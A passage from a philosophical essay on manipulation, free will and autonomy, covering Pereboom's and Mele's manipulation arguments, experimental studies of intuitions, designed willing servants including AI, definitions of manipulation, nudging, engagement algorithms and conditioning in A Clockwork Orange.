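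Ernie is a serious problem for accounts based on bypassing. On those accounts, the psychologists who gave Sweet Sally a killer's values undermined her responsibility because they bypassed her capacity to assess and reject values. Diana finished her work when Ernie was a single cell, with no such capacity to bypass. As he grew up, he listened to arguments, learned from his mistakes and presumably dropped some of what Mary taught him, as other people do. Any influence that bypasses his judgment is matched by a similar one that bypasses the judgment of his twin in the other universe, so bypassing can't explain why Ernie would be unfree and his twin free.

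Ernie is also a clearer example than Huxley's Alpha, because the hatchery may have left the Alpha unable to question his post, which would be a defect in his present abilities. Ernie can question anything, although Diana knows in advance what he will conclude.

### Looking for a relevant difference

The most obvious soft-line reply is that Plum and Ernie, unlike ordinary people, are someone else's tools. The philosopher William Lycan suggested adding a condition that a free agent must not be another person's puppet. Pereboom's spontaneous machine and the story of Natalie, whose values a storm changed overnight, are both meant to show that such a condition is arbitrary.

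Kearns asks whether Diana's manipulation is part of what makes Ernie unfree. If it is, ordinary people in a deterministic world lack part of what makes him unfree, and line 2 is false. If determinism alone makes him unfree, Diana is irrelevant to the argument, and only someone who already rejects compatibilism has a reason to accept line 1. This is a good objection to using Ernie's case as a proof. An incompatibilist can still reply that Diana's role draws attention to something already present in ordinary life that people overlook.

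Philosophers have tried to separate the effect of manipulation from that of determinism by removing determinism from the stories. In Kearns's version, the zygote Diana creates leaves Ernie with a small chance, every few seconds, of becoming incapacitated. This never happens, and he does everything she planned, although nothing guaranteed it. De Marco and Cyr adapt a case of Mele's about Paru, a kind woman whom manipulators change overnight as they changed Sally. Paru dislikes her twin neighbours, Peter and Pecker. The past and the laws of nature leave it open until the last moment whether she will kill Peter, kill Pecker or fall unconscious, and she kills Peter. Many people will excuse her even though she could have done something else. Cases like hers are a problem for incompatibilists who believe that people have free will, because the manipulation seems to excuse Paru even without determinism.

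It is less clear that a designed agent is equally excused when determinism is removed. Kearns finds it far from obvious that the new Ernie is unfree. De Marco and Cyr know of only one detailed story about a designed agent who meets the usual incompatibilist conditions for free will, and they say it is hard to write one in which the agent still seems not responsible. This suggests that people react to Sally and Ernie for different reasons. Sally lost a character of her own, while much of what is disturbing about Ernie may be that his future was already settled.

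Other soft-line replies apply to only some of the cases. Fischer holds that Plum is responsible in the second case but not in the first. Pereboom explains in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* that Fischer requires responsible agents to own the mechanism that produces their actions. Directly controlling Plum's brain violates this condition, but designing him only at the beginning of his life doesn't.

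Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, argues that Plum doesn't even act intentionally in the first case. He compares it to Christopher Peacocke's story of a neurophysiologist who reads a man's intentions and decides to produce exactly the nerve impulses that will carry them out. The man's arm moves as he intended, but the neurophysiologist decides whether it moves. If Plum's decision likewise depends on what another agent chooses to do inside his head, the first case isn't an example of unfree action, because Plum isn't acting intentionally. In a later version, Pereboom has the neuroscientists press one button before Plum deliberates and then leave him alone, which makes it easier to think the decision is still his.

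Even if Fischer and Buckareff are right about the first case, incompatibilists can start from the second case or from Ernie. In *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, McKenna (2014) calls this the general weakness of soft-line replies. Whatever condition a compatibilist adds, an opponent can usually rewrite the story so that the agent meets it. Moore (2024) gives an example in *Compatibilism, Manipulation, and the Hard-Line Reply*. Some philosophers have proposed that manipulated people differ from others because somebody has singled them out, while determinism affects everyone equally. Moore replies that there could be billions of manipulators, each controlling one person.

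### Accepting that the designed agent is free

McKenna recommends a hard-line reply whenever a case comes close to satisfying the compatibilist's conditions. Frankfurt had already accepted that people with implanted characters can be responsible for what they do. McKenna adds an argument that reverses Pereboom's, starting from the ordinary determined agent and reasoning back to the manipulated one.

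McKenna starts with the fourth case, in which Plum is as complex as anyone we know. Plum can feel remorse or pride about the murder, resent an insult and be grateful for a favour. An open-minded person who hasn't made up their mind about determinism would not think it obvious that he isn't responsible. But Pereboom says the other three cases don't differ from this one in any relevant respect, so it isn't obvious in the first case either. McKenna claims only to have put the argument's first premise in doubt, not to have shown that Plum is responsible in the first case.

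This is fair but incomplete. If the cases really are alike, their likeness doesn't favour either verdict. But many readers are confident that the Plum with the radio receiver isn't responsible, and merely undecided about the ordinary one. Someone who is confident about one case and undecided about another just like it has some reason to settle the undecided case to match. McKenna accepts that the first case gives Pereboom some advantage and says that we have to weigh both considerations.

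Sofia Jeppsson, whom Moore quotes, tries to weaken this confidence with the example of a holographic doctor in a television series, who was programmed from the start. Viewers follow him as he weighs his reasons and worries about decisions, and they seldom think about the engineer who wrote his program. Jeppsson argues that a designed agent seems much more responsible when people see things from its perspective. But viewers who forget about the engineer may be overlooking something relevant, since Plum would presumably also feel free while the neuroscientists were pressing their buttons.

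Moore's own objection begins with a scientist who moves Plum's arm so that Plum shoots White without wanting to. Nobody would hold Plum responsible. The scientist then intervenes further and further back in the causal chain, until he is working on the part of Plum's brain that produces the desire to kill. Moore thinks that moving the intervention back doesn't make Plum responsible. A hard-liner can answer that going around Plum's reasons differs importantly from giving him reasons. Plum's opinion of murder doesn't affect what happens when the scientist moves his arm, but it does when the scientist gives him a desire he can consider and reject.

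The philosopher Patrick Todd has argued that incompatibilists need only show that being part of Diana's plan makes Ernie somewhat less to blame, not that it removes all his responsibility. If he is less to blame, and he is no different from other people in a deterministic world, then determinism reduces everyone's blame. According to De Marco and Cyr, Justin Capes and Hannah Tierney have argued that someone could accept this conclusion and still be a compatibilist, because people who deserve a little less blame can still deserve some.

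Todd also imagines that God designed the universe knowing that Ernie would selfishly kill a man named Jones. It would be strange for God to blame Ernie for this. Todd thinks the best explanation is that Ernie isn't to blame, but Matt King points out that this would make it just as strange for anyone else to blame him. Yet God's blame seems worse than a neighbour's. If Jones had a widow, she might have a right to be angry with Ernie, whereas God helped bring about the murder. So a designer may lose the right to blame an agent it designed, while other people keep that right.

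### Losing autonomy without losing responsibility

Perhaps people who say that Ernie isn't responsible are mistaking a real lack of autonomy for a lack of responsibility. Fischer argues that these stories show the victim's lack of autonomy, and that people can be responsible without being autonomous. On this view Ernie can be fully to blame for what he does at thirty, even though Diana planned his whole life.

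In ordinary life, people can be responsible for what they do without being autonomous. A smoker who misses an appointment because he went to buy cigarettes lacks autonomy with respect to smoking, but the people left waiting may be right to blame him. Blame has a lot to do with how people treat each other. If Ernie cheated a business partner, the partner could reasonably say that Ernie knew it was wrong, thought about it for a week and was capable of being honest. Diana's plan doesn't seem to make that complaint less reasonable. Autonomy has more to do with who is running a person's life, and Diana has at least as good a claim to be running Ernie's life as he has.

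One problem with Fischer's suggestion is that someone could repeat the manipulation argument with "autonomous" in place of "responsible". If Ernie isn't autonomous, and people in a deterministic world don't differ from him in any relevant way, then they aren't autonomous either. A compatibilist about autonomy would still have to find a relevant difference.

However, the difference between a designer and natural causes is easier to find in the case of autonomy, because governing oneself contrasts with being governed by somebody else. A country isn't a colony just because its soil and climate dictate what it can grow, but it may be one if a foreign power writes its laws, even if the laws are good and the citizens like them. Diana has plans for Ernie, whereas genes and weather have no plans for anyone. The condition that Pereboom found arbitrary for responsibility therefore seems a natural part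 of autonomy. It doesn't explain what went wrong for Natalie, since the storm had no plans either, but self-government can also break down without anyone taking over. Natalie lost values that she had lived by for years, while Ernie never lost any, so a complaint on his behalf has to be about Diana.

How serious that complaint is depends on what Diana did. She never intervenes after Ernie's conception, and he reasons as well as anybody. She seems to control him because she foresaw his choices in detail and picked his atoms to produce them. If she had known only that the zygote would probably grow into a curious and stubborn man, she would have little more control over his life than parents who choose an embryo because it is likely to be musical. Design therefore seems to threaten autonomy more when the designer foresees and intends more of the agent's life, and when the designer stands ready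 to correct the agent if the plan goes wrong. No human designer has Diana's knowledge, so a real designer who wanted comparable control would need to limit what the agent could later learn or reconsider, or to keep intervening. Either would be objectionable for reasons that don't depend on determinism.

### What people think about manipulated agents

Much of this debate relies on intuitions about invented cases, and psychologists and philosophers have tested whether other people share them. Sripada (2011), in *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, asked 240 people to read about Bill, who thinks carefully, kills a Mrs White and wholeheartedly approves of the killing. They also read about Dr Z, an expert in indoctrination who planned to take an infant from an orphanage and bring him up to want her dead. Half of the participants read that Dr Z had carried out this plan on Bill. The others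 read that another family adopted Bill at the last minute and that he came to hate Mrs White by pure chance. In the second group, 91% agreed that Bill killed her of his own free will, compared with 36% in the first.

Sripada also asked whether Bill had acted on false or missing information, and whether the killing failed to reflect who he was "deep down inside". People who thought so tended to say he lacked free will. In a statistical model, these two beliefs accounted for 82% of the effect of the manipulation, and the remaining effect was not statistically significant. Sripada then gave another 120 people the manipulation story with an extra paragraph, in which Bill had learned about right and wrong, knew the truth about Mrs White and wasn't in the grip of an irresistible impulse. This time 66% said he killed her of his own free will. Sripada concludes that people excuse manipulated agents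 mostly because they imagine the manipulation has damaged those agents, which is what compatibilists would expect.

The increase from 36% to 66% is good evidence that imagined damage matters. The statistical model is weaker evidence, because someone who has already decided to excuse Bill might for that reason say that the murder doesn't reflect his true self. In *Outsourcing the Deep Self*, Björnsson defended Sripada's general method but came to the opposite conclusion from new data. Björnsson found that the effect depended largely on the thought that factors outside the agent's control ultimately explained the action, as Pereboom had claimed. Most of the effect didn't depend on beliefs about poor information or a hidden true self.

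In *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, Murray and Lombrozo (2016) ran seven experiments, each with 480 people, to try to isolate which features of a manipulator affect judgments of responsibility and free will. In one of their six stories, something falls from a skyscraper into a businessman's coffee, and he jumps up and knocks over a table, which kills a man. The researchers varied what fell and why. Participants rated the businessman's responsibility on a scale from 1 to 7 that combined moral responsibility, free will, blame and causation.

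The second agent's rating didn't differ significantly according to whether the first cause was a person or a pigeon, whether that person acted intentionally, or whether they foresaw the second agent's reaction. If they intended the reaction, the average rating fell slightly, from 4.93 to 4.53. When the second agent meant to kill, the drop was somewhat larger if the first person also intended the death, from 5.44 to 4.87. Bypassing had the largest effect. When the tourist on the skyscraper merely arranged for the businessman to face a scalding that he would rather kill than suffer, the average across the stories was 5.42. When the tourist used a drug that made the businessman want to kill, it was 3.63, below the middle of the scale. Since determinism doesn't by itself involve bypassing, Murray and Lombrozo argue that the two premises of the manipulation argument can't both be true if ordinary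 intuitions decide the first one.

Other studies they summarise suggest that a manipulator's intentions matter too. Phillips and Shaw (2015) found that people blamed workers less for attacking a village if their government had intentionally manipulated them into it than if its influence was unintentional. Feltz (2013) tested Pereboom's four cases and found that judgments of free will, responsibility and blame differed significantly across all four. Ordinary people therefore don't seem to share the view that there is no relevant difference between the cases. Feltz's participants also excused people less when the manipulation came from a brain tumour than when it came from another agent.

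These results are less informative about agents like Ernie, because a drug in someone's coffee changes an adult who already has a character, and even Dr Z began with an infant who already existed. Sripada believes that stories in which a designer creates all of the agent's mental states don't make people think the agent is unfree.

Neither Sripada nor Murray and Lombrozo asked about autonomy, so they didn't test Fischer's suggestion directly. The separate ratings in Murray and Lombrozo's last experiment fit it slightly, because bypassing lowered ratings of the second agent's free will by 2.45 points and ratings of moral responsibility by 1.90. If participants understood "free will" as something like being in charge of oneself, they may have thought that manipulation reduced it more than it reduced responsibility.

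### Made to enjoy serving

In Douglas Adams's novel *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*, diners meet an animal bred to want to be eaten, which recommends parts of its own body. Its clear and cheerful consent makes one of the diners feel worse about ordering it. Philosophers have raised a similar problem about servants, including artificial ones, designed to want to serve. For artificial servants, the problem arises only if their interests matter morally in their own right, because otherwise they cannot be wronged.

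In *The Ethics of Robot Servitude* (2007) and *Designing People to Serve* (2012), the American philosopher Steve Petersen argues that it could be permissible to design people, artificial or organic, who by nature want to do tasks that we find unpleasant. In his view, slavery forces people to give up their own aims for someone else's, but a robot person designed to love doing laundry would be pursuing its own aim. It didn't choose to love laundry, just as humans didn't choose to love sugar or their children. Nor can it complain that its makers should have given it a better life, because a robot with other tastes would have been a different robot.

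In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020), Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue that if an AI deserves the same moral consideration as a human being, its designers should give it an appropriate sense of its own worth and the freedom to explore and revise its values. One of their examples is a conscious probe designed to enjoy a fatal scientific mission into the Sun. The probe dies happy, but its makers have built it to value its own life far too little. It resembles Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife, who may be content because she doesn't see that her own wishes matter as much as her husband's.

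The two requirements would forbid the probe and probably Adams's animal, but not every willing servant. A laundry robot could meet both: it might know that it matters as much as its owner does, try painting for a year and return to laundry because it liked laundry better. Adam Bales goes further in *Against Willing Servitude* (2025), arguing that designing AIs with moral status to be willing servants would violate their autonomy. Anyone who holds this view must explain why a designer's influence is worse than that of evolution or a parent. The contrast between Diana and blind forces supplies part of an answer, since evolution has no plans for anyone. Parents do have plans, but decent parents give their children values mainly for the children's sake and expect them to depart from the plan, whereas the maker of a willing servant chooses its central desire for someone else's benefit.

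Designing a servant's preferences could wrong the servant even though the servant didn't exist at the time. When the dean's brainwashers made Beth love twelve-hour days, she lost a life that she valued. The laundry robot had no earlier life to lose, and it wouldn't have existed without the design. But a wrong doesn't always make someone worse off than they would otherwise have been. If a couple conceived a child only because a slave owner had paid for one, they would wrong the child, who would have a claim to be free once it existed, even if its life were worth living and it would never have been born without the payment.

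A designer can wrong a servant in the same way by making it unable to recognise its own worth or reconsider its work, since it will have claims to both once it exists. The case is harder if the servant has these abilities and still prefers to serve. Petersen's defence is most convincing here, because the makers have taken nothing from the servant and haven't stopped it from doing anything it wants to do. But the servant's consent alone can't justify the arrangement, because the makers chose the desire that produces it. They would do better to show that the servant could refuse, by leaving it able to stop work and giving it somewhere else to go. If they are confident that it loves its work, they have little reason to prevent it from leaving.

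## Manipulation and other ways of influencing preferences

Parents, friends, advertisers and governments influence what people want every day. Thought experiments about free will involve more drastic changes, such as a team of psychologists replacing a kind woman's values overnight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) calls this wholesale reprogramming "global manipulation" and contrasts it with ordinary manipulation, such as guilt trips, nagging and emotional blackmail. Few philosophers have asked whether ordinary manipulation has the same effect on a smaller scale.

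### Seven ways to change someone's diet

Suppose various people want a man called Tom to eat less meat. They could try any of the following:

| Influence | What someone does | How it reaches Tom's preference |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | A friend shows him figures on farming and the climate. | He weighs the reasons and may change his mind. |
| Education | A cookery teacher shows him how to make and judge vegetarian food. | He becomes better able to compare the options himself. |
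| Advertising | A company shows athletes eating its bean burgers. | He associates the burgers with strength, perhaps without believing that they would make him strong. |
| Nudging | His office canteen puts the lentil curry where he will see it first. | He takes the curry more often, perhaps without liking meat any less. |
| Conditioning | A clinic repeatedly gives him bacon with a drug that makes him sick. | The smell of bacon disgusts him, whatever he thinks about eating it. |
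| Deception | His sister tells him, falsely, that his doctor rang about his heart. | He reasons well from a false belief. |
| Coercion | His employer threatens to sack him if he eats meat. | He still prefers meat, but not at the price of his job. |

Persuasion and education threaten Tom's autonomy least, because they give him more to judge with. But the friend could cite only the figures that support the argument, and a teacher can indoctrinate.

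Coercion has little effect on Tom's preferences. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines coercion as constraining someone's options so that the only rational course is the one the coercer intends. Tom knows what his employer is doing and can resent it. He has lost some freedom of action, but his taste for bacon is as much his own as before. His sister's lie doesn't change his deeper values either, since he always wanted to stay healthy. But he would lose his new preference for lentils if he rang the doctor, and until then he is pursuing his own aim by a means she chose.

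Philosophers disagree more about advertising. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith compared a person it targets to a man whom demons fill with a passion "sometimes for silk shirts, sometimes for kitchenware". Robert Arrington replied that advertising very rarely undermines anyone's autonomy, and Michael Phillips collected evidence that critics vastly overestimate its power. Even an advertisement that works may do little harm to autonomy. If Tom tries bean burgers because of the athletes but keeps buying them because he likes the taste, the company introduced a preference that he then tested for himself.

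### What makes an influence manipulative?

People usually use the word "manipulation" for influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion, and they usually mean it as a criticism. Philosophers often cite the example of Iago in Shakespeare's *Othello*, who hints that Othello's wife is unfaithful and uses her misplaced handkerchief as evidence. Othello concludes, as Iago intended, that she has betrayed him, and kills her. A good definition of manipulation has to cover what Iago does, but it should also cover milder cases without condemning much of ordinary life.

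Some philosophers say that manipulation bypasses reason. Their best example would be a subliminal message that made people want a Coke without noticing the message, if such messages worked as well as many people imagine. But Iago doesn't bypass Othello's reasoning, since his plan depends on Othello drawing conclusions from the handkerchief. A broader definition could count every non-rational influence as manipulation. That would cover many of Iago's tricks, but it would also cover a frightening photograph on a cigarette packet and a job candidate who wears a suit to an interview.

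Massimo Renzo thinks manipulators subvert reason instead of bypassing it. They exploit people's ability to reason in order to stop them from responding properly to their reasons. This definition describes Iago very well, but it is harder to apply when someone's reasons conflict. If a fundraiser plays on a man's guilt until he gives away his savings, he may be responding well to moral reasons and badly to reasons of self-interest, so the definition needs to specify which reasons count.

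Susser and colleagues propose that manipulation is intentional, hidden influence that targets and exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. An influence is hidden if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on internal documents about Facebook's alleged ability to detect when teenagers felt insecure or worthless. Facebook said it had never used this information to target advertisements. If a company did show a girl an advertisement for diet pills when she felt worst about herself, she would see the advertisement but not know why it had appeared then.

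A teenager who nags his parents for a new phone is a counterexample to the view that manipulation must be hidden. Susser and colleagues suspect that people who openly tempt others or make them feel guilty have usually tried to hide what they are doing and failed, but the teenager never tried to hide his method or his aim. Susser and colleagues add that a target who notices an influence can take it into account. But people who know that their mother is making them feel guilty don't always find her easier to resist.

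In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) compares manipulating people to adjusting their psychological levers. On his account, beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should match what people think they have reason to do, and emotions should suit the situation. To manipulate people is to try to make them fall short of these ideals. This covers a wide range of cases. Iago gives Othello false beliefs and unwarranted jealousy. A man who sulks because it is his friend's turn to choose the restaurant tries to make her give his wishes more weight than they deserve. B. F. Skinner's students supposedly agreed to pay attention to him only when he stepped towards the door, and he ended up lecturing from the hallway. If the story is true, they gave him a desire to move that matched no reason he believed he had.

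On Noggle's account, the ideals that matter are the ones the influencer accepts, just as a lie is something the speaker believes is false. Oddly, this means that a sincere racist who stirs up a crowd's fear of its neighbours isn't manipulating the crowd, because he thinks the fear is appropriate. Noggle accepts this and says that the racist is guilty of something else, possibly something worse. Nagging is another difficulty, since it needn't give anyone a faulty belief, desire or emotion. In a 2025 book, Noggle suggests that such pressure works by making people act against their better judgment. That is true of some parents who give in to a child's nagging for a phone, but others may reasonably decide that buying the phone is worth it to end the nagging.

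Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, requires less of manipulators, who needn't want to lead anybody astray. They choose a method because it works, not because it reveals reasons to the other person. For example, a political consultant might test a hundred slogans and use whichever wins the most votes, true or false. Klenk first called this attitude carelessness but later preferred "indifference", explaining in *Rethinking Manipulation* that the earlier word made schemers like Iago sound lazy. The definition seems too broad. Suppose a car dealer hands out accurate safety reports only because they sell more cars than anything else does. The dealer is indifferent to whether the reports reveal reasons, but they do, and the customers seem to have nothing to complain about.

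Noggle's and Klenk's definitions are better for judging the influencer than for finding out what has happened to the person influenced. The sincere racist and a cynical one who gives the same speech may leave their audiences equally frightened and unable to think fairly about their neighbours. Shlomo Cohen doubts that any set of necessary and sufficient conditions can capture manipulation. Anne Barnhill suggests that for many purposes it is more useful to identify what is worrying about a particular influence, and this seems right for anyone interested in autonomy.

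### When manipulation undermines autonomy

Sarah Buss argues that the duty not to manipulate people has little to do with autonomy. Manipulators usually leave the choice to the other person, and Buss thinks autonomous people wouldn't always object to being manipulated. Courtship, for example, often involves a good deal of manipulation. One reply is that people who act on false beliefs or under pressure are less able to achieve the aims they have chosen for themselves, even if the manipulation doesn't change those aims.

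How serious manipulation is depends on what it changes. The friend who gives in to the sulking man eats a meal she didn't want, but she still prefers the other restaurant and can insist on it next week. Gaslighting, which means making people doubt their own judgment so that they rely on someone else's, is far more serious. A woman whose husband has convinced her that she can't trust her memory has lost some of the competence she needs for every decision, including whether to believe him.

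Manipulation can also protect a person's autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a woman who has autonomously decided to leave an abusive partner. When she is tempted to go back, a friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. This slightly reduces her control over one evening but preserves her control over a large part of her life. The friend may have done the right thing, although helping her without manipulation would have been better.

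### Do nudges change preferences or only choices?

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised nudges, which are deliberate changes to the setting of a choice, meant to steer people towards better decisions without coercing them. For example, an employer can enrol staff in a pension unless they opt out, and a canteen can put healthier food at eye level.

Many nudges change what people choose without changing what they prefer. When an employer enrols workers in a pension by default, one worker may have wanted to save for years but never filled in the form. Another may still prefer to spend the money, but not enough to look up how to leave the scheme. The default needn't have changed either worker's view of saving. Likewise, a diner may take the lentil curry because he saw it first and still like bacon more.

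The wording of a medical choice may well go further and change which option a patient prefers. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% of patients survive it than if they hear that 10% die. But a preference that depends on which wording the patient hears wasn't very settled to begin with, so a surgeon who picks the first wording has helped to form a preference more than replaced one. Nutrition labels can change preferences too, but they do it by giving people information. And a nudge that at first changes only Tom's lunches may change his tastes if he eats the curry for a year and grows fond of it.

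Whether a nudge changes a preference doesn't settle whether it is objectionable. Susser and colleagues think nutrition labels aren't manipulative, because they are open and help people reflect, but find the canteen's arrangement of food plausibly manipulative, because it works outside people's awareness and exploits a bias. Its benefits might still justify it. Defenders of nudging point out that something has to go at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry answers that passengers on a crowded underground train can't avoid bumping into one another, but this doesn't excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival out of the door to make him late for a job interview.

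That answer shows that an influence can be wrong even if something like it was bound to happen. But the man on the train means to harm his rival and leaves him no choice, whereas the canteen manager could put up a sign explaining the layout, and Tom could read it and still walk on to the bacon. The manager might still be wrong about what is good for Tom. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) makes the general point that people usually know more about their own lives than the outsiders who steer them. For instance, a manager who moves everybody towards lentils doesn't know whose doctor has told them to eat more meat.

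### Manipulation without a manipulator

Most definitions of manipulation require an intention, though perhaps not a conscious one. In an example of Kate Manne's, Joan sends extravagant presents to relatives who give her too little attention. The presents make them feel guilty, and Manne thinks Joan is manipulating them even though she never consciously means to. Marcia Baron thinks it can be enough to want someone to do something and to be reckless about how one gets them to do it. It is less clear what to say about software that selects whatever holds people's attention, because, unlike Joan, it has no mind.

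*The Right to One's Own Reasons* (Graff, 2025) describes Alice, who is looking at an invented social network called Sharely one evening. She sees many photographs of her friends at parties and grows dissatisfied with her evenings at home. Then an advertisement appears for a concert by a band she vaguely likes, and she buys two tickets. Sharely's owners have trained an algorithm to maximise the time people spend on the site and the number of advertisements they click. It has learned that people like Alice tend to click on advertisements for nights out after seeing such photographs.

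Graff argues that standard definitions of manipulation can't explain what is wrong here, because it is unclear who has the necessary intention. Most philosophical accounts trace a company's intentions to those of its members, and perhaps nobody at this company foresaw the effect on people like Alice. The claim that an algorithm has intentions is also highly controversial. In Jongepier and Klenk's collection *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, Cappuccio, Sandis and Wyatt similarly treat manipulation by systems that maximise engagement as emerging from many interactions, without any one person intending it.

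Graff therefore drops the question of manipulation. On this view, there is a moral objection to an online influence if it predictably puts people's autonomy at risk and whoever exerts it could refrain. Autonomous people can act for good reasons, and their reasons fit their broader commitments and plans. An algorithm that rewards clicks may get people to act on things that are not reasons, and may weaken their ability to recognise good reasons. It may also encourage them to act on passing impulses that have little to do with the rest of their lives.

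But much innocent influence does the same. In Graff's variation, Alice is in the same anxious mood when her friend Brandon happens to send a message inviting her to the concert. If she says yes just as thoughtlessly, her decision seems no more autonomous than her decision to click on the advertisement. To separate the two cases, Jessica Pepp and her colleagues suggest that an influence counts as manipulation only if it occurs partly because it tends to have such an effect. Brandon would have sent the message whatever Alice's mood, whereas the photographs and the advertisement appeared together because that combination works on people like her.

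Graff objects that nobody can explain the individual outputs of a complex algorithm. That seems too pessimistic, because a company can know that it trained a system to produce clicks without knowing why the system chose a particular photograph. The training also makes Sharely a greater threat to Alice's autonomy than Brandon is, even if Sharely's effect on any one evening is small. If she stopped responding to parties, the algorithm would try something else, whereas the weather and her friends' chance messages don't adjust when she drifts away. The algorithm still has no plans for her life, unlike the goddess Diana, who had plans for Ernie's.

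Klenk reaches a similar conclusion by separating manipulating from being manipulated. In his view, behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way, so technology can manipulate people whether or not it has intentions. If Othello had come to suspect his wife because of a bad dream, killing her would have been just as terrible, but nobody would have manipulated him. Applying this to Alice requires identifying an injustice that Sharely has done her, and a few photographs of real parties may not count as one.

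### Conditioning by force and by request

Conditioning seems clearly to bypass reason, but people sometimes choose it. In *Autonomy, Value, and Conditioned Desire*, Noggle (1995) imagines an eccentric psychologist who kidnaps Jack and conditions him to want to bark like a dog at anyone wearing a necktie. The urge persists after Jack escapes. In a second case, Hansel wants to be less distractible at work, so he arranges for a colleague to give him a cookie whenever he works hard. After three months the cookies stop, but he still wants to work. Jack's desire seems alien to him, whereas Hansel's seems to be his own.

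Hansel's consent isn't enough to explain why his desires are his own, because conditioning can also produce consent. Another of Noggle's psychologists conditions Gretel to want to return to the laboratory for more conditioning. She then agrees to it, but her agreement doesn't make the resulting desires her own.

Noggle's explanation is that conditioning can leave people with a "quasi-belief", a mental state that helps to produce desires as a belief does but is cut off from the rest of what they think. Someone who wants to drink what is in a glass because they think it is a milkshake will stop wanting it on learning that it is motor oil. But if Jack's kidnapper shocked him whenever he failed to bark, Jack may go on acting as though barking prevents pain, and learning that it doesn't will not remove the urge. On this account, a desire is alien if it comes from a quasi-belief that contradicts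 what the person believes. Hansel's desire to work hard could be alien too. If he was starving and the cookies were his only food, he might now act as though hard work relieves hunger, which he knows is false. If the cookies instead made him feel proud, and he believes that hard work is good for his self-esteem, the desire is his own.

This theory explains why therapy for a phobia can make someone more autonomous. Suppose Ruth knows that her neighbour's spaniel is harmless but panics whenever she sees it, so she walks an extra mile to avoid meeting it in the park. She asks a therapist to condition the fear away, and afterwards she prefers the short route through the park. The therapist has brought her feelings into line with what she already believed.

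But the theory gives too little weight to where people's beliefs come from. Jack's kidnapper could then brainwash him into believing that neckties are gods and that barking is a way to worship them. Jack's urge would match his new beliefs, so it would no longer count as alien, although he would be even further from governing himself.

### *A Clockwork Orange*

In Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange* (1962), Alex, a violent teenager, volunteers for the Ludovico technique to get out of prison early. Doctors inject him with a drug that makes him ill while they show him films of atrocities, until the thought of violence makes him ill. The soundtrack is Beethoven, so the treatment also unintentionally spoils music he loves. Shorter and Bélanger (Oxford University Press, 2012) point out that Alex signed a form without understanding the details. Attendants hold him down when he resists the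 injections, and when he later complains about the results, officials tell him they are "a consequence of your choice".

LitCharts' *A Clockwork Orange* quotes the prison chaplain, who wonders whether someone who chooses to be bad may be better than "a man who has the good imposed upon him". But the treatment only makes Alex unable to bear the thought of hurting people. He sees no reason not to hurt them, so he doesn't really want to be good. The doctors have given him something very like the phobia that Ruth asked her therapist to remove.

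Still, conditioning isn't wrong just because it adds an aversion. Smokers sometimes ask for treatment that makes cigarettes disgust them, and they may govern themselves better as a result. The important difference is that Ruth and the smokers use conditioning to carry out their own decisions, while Alex's treatment carries out the state's. Ruth and the smokers understand roughly what will happen, they decided using values the conditioning didn't supply, and they can stop if they change their minds. If Alex had come to hate his own violence, understood the treatment and stayed free to leave, the same nausea would have been much more like the smokers' disgust.

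Consent shouldn't require perfect understanding. Pugh (2020), in *Autonomy, Rationality, and Contemporary Bioethics*, warns that a theory of autonomy can be too demanding, and so deny people authority over their own treatment, or too lax, and so give weight to harmful decisions that aren't really theirs. A patient can consent to an operation without foreseeing every side effect, and even the doctors didn't expect Alex to lose his enjoyment of Beethoven. But Alex didn't know the main thing the doctors were going to do to him.

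A conditioned preference can also be a person's own because it fits what they already believed and wanted, even if they didn't consent to the conditioning. If a therapist secretly cured Ruth's fear after she had mentioned wanting to be rid of it, the therapist would have wronged her by not asking. Yet her new preference for walking through the park would still fit her earlier beliefs and wishes, and she would probably be glad to keep it. Alex had no earlier wish to be rid of his violence, and wanted only to get out of prison.

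## How far preferences can be engineered in practice

The hatchery, the dean's brainwashers and the Ludovico technique are invented, so they work as well as the story or argument requires. Experiments on real people have produced much smaller changes, many of them in what people believed or did rather than in what they wanted.

Suppose Tom's friends, his canteen and the bean-burger company are still trying to get him to eat less meat. He may come to believe that lentils are good for his heart, his attitude to vegetarian food in general may improve, or his behaviour may change because the canteen has moved the curry. He could still prefer bacon in all three cases. A researcher who wanted to show that he now prefers lentils would have to offer him both on equal terms and see him choose the lentils, ideally after he had learned that they do nothing for his heart and everyone had stopped rewarding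 him for eating them.

Researchers often give the size of a change in standard deviations, which measure how much people in a group typically differ. A change of 0.2 would move someone from the middle of the group to above 58% of it, and a change of 0.5 to above 69%.

### Conditioning

Classical conditioning pairs a stimulus with an event that already provokes a reaction, until the stimulus provokes a similar reaction by itself. Ilene Bernstein (1978), in *Learned Taste Aversions in Children Receiving Chemotherapy*, gave children with cancer an unusual flavour of ice cream shortly before drugs that made them sick. When she offered it again weeks later, about 20% of them chose to eat it, compared with about 70% of children who had received only the ice cream or only the drugs. The study had 41 children, but it is good evidence that a single pairing can create an aversion.

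Operant conditioning uses rewards and punishments to make an action more or less frequent. In *Megastudies Improve the Impact of Applied Behavioural Science*, Katherine Milkman and colleagues (2021) tested 54 four-week programmes on 61,293 members of an American gym chain. Many of the programmes paid small rewards for visits. About 45% of the 54 programmes significantly increased weekly visits, by 9% to 27%, but only 8% had a measurable effect after the four weeks ended. Most people who came more often for the rewards apparently didn't learn to want the exercise.

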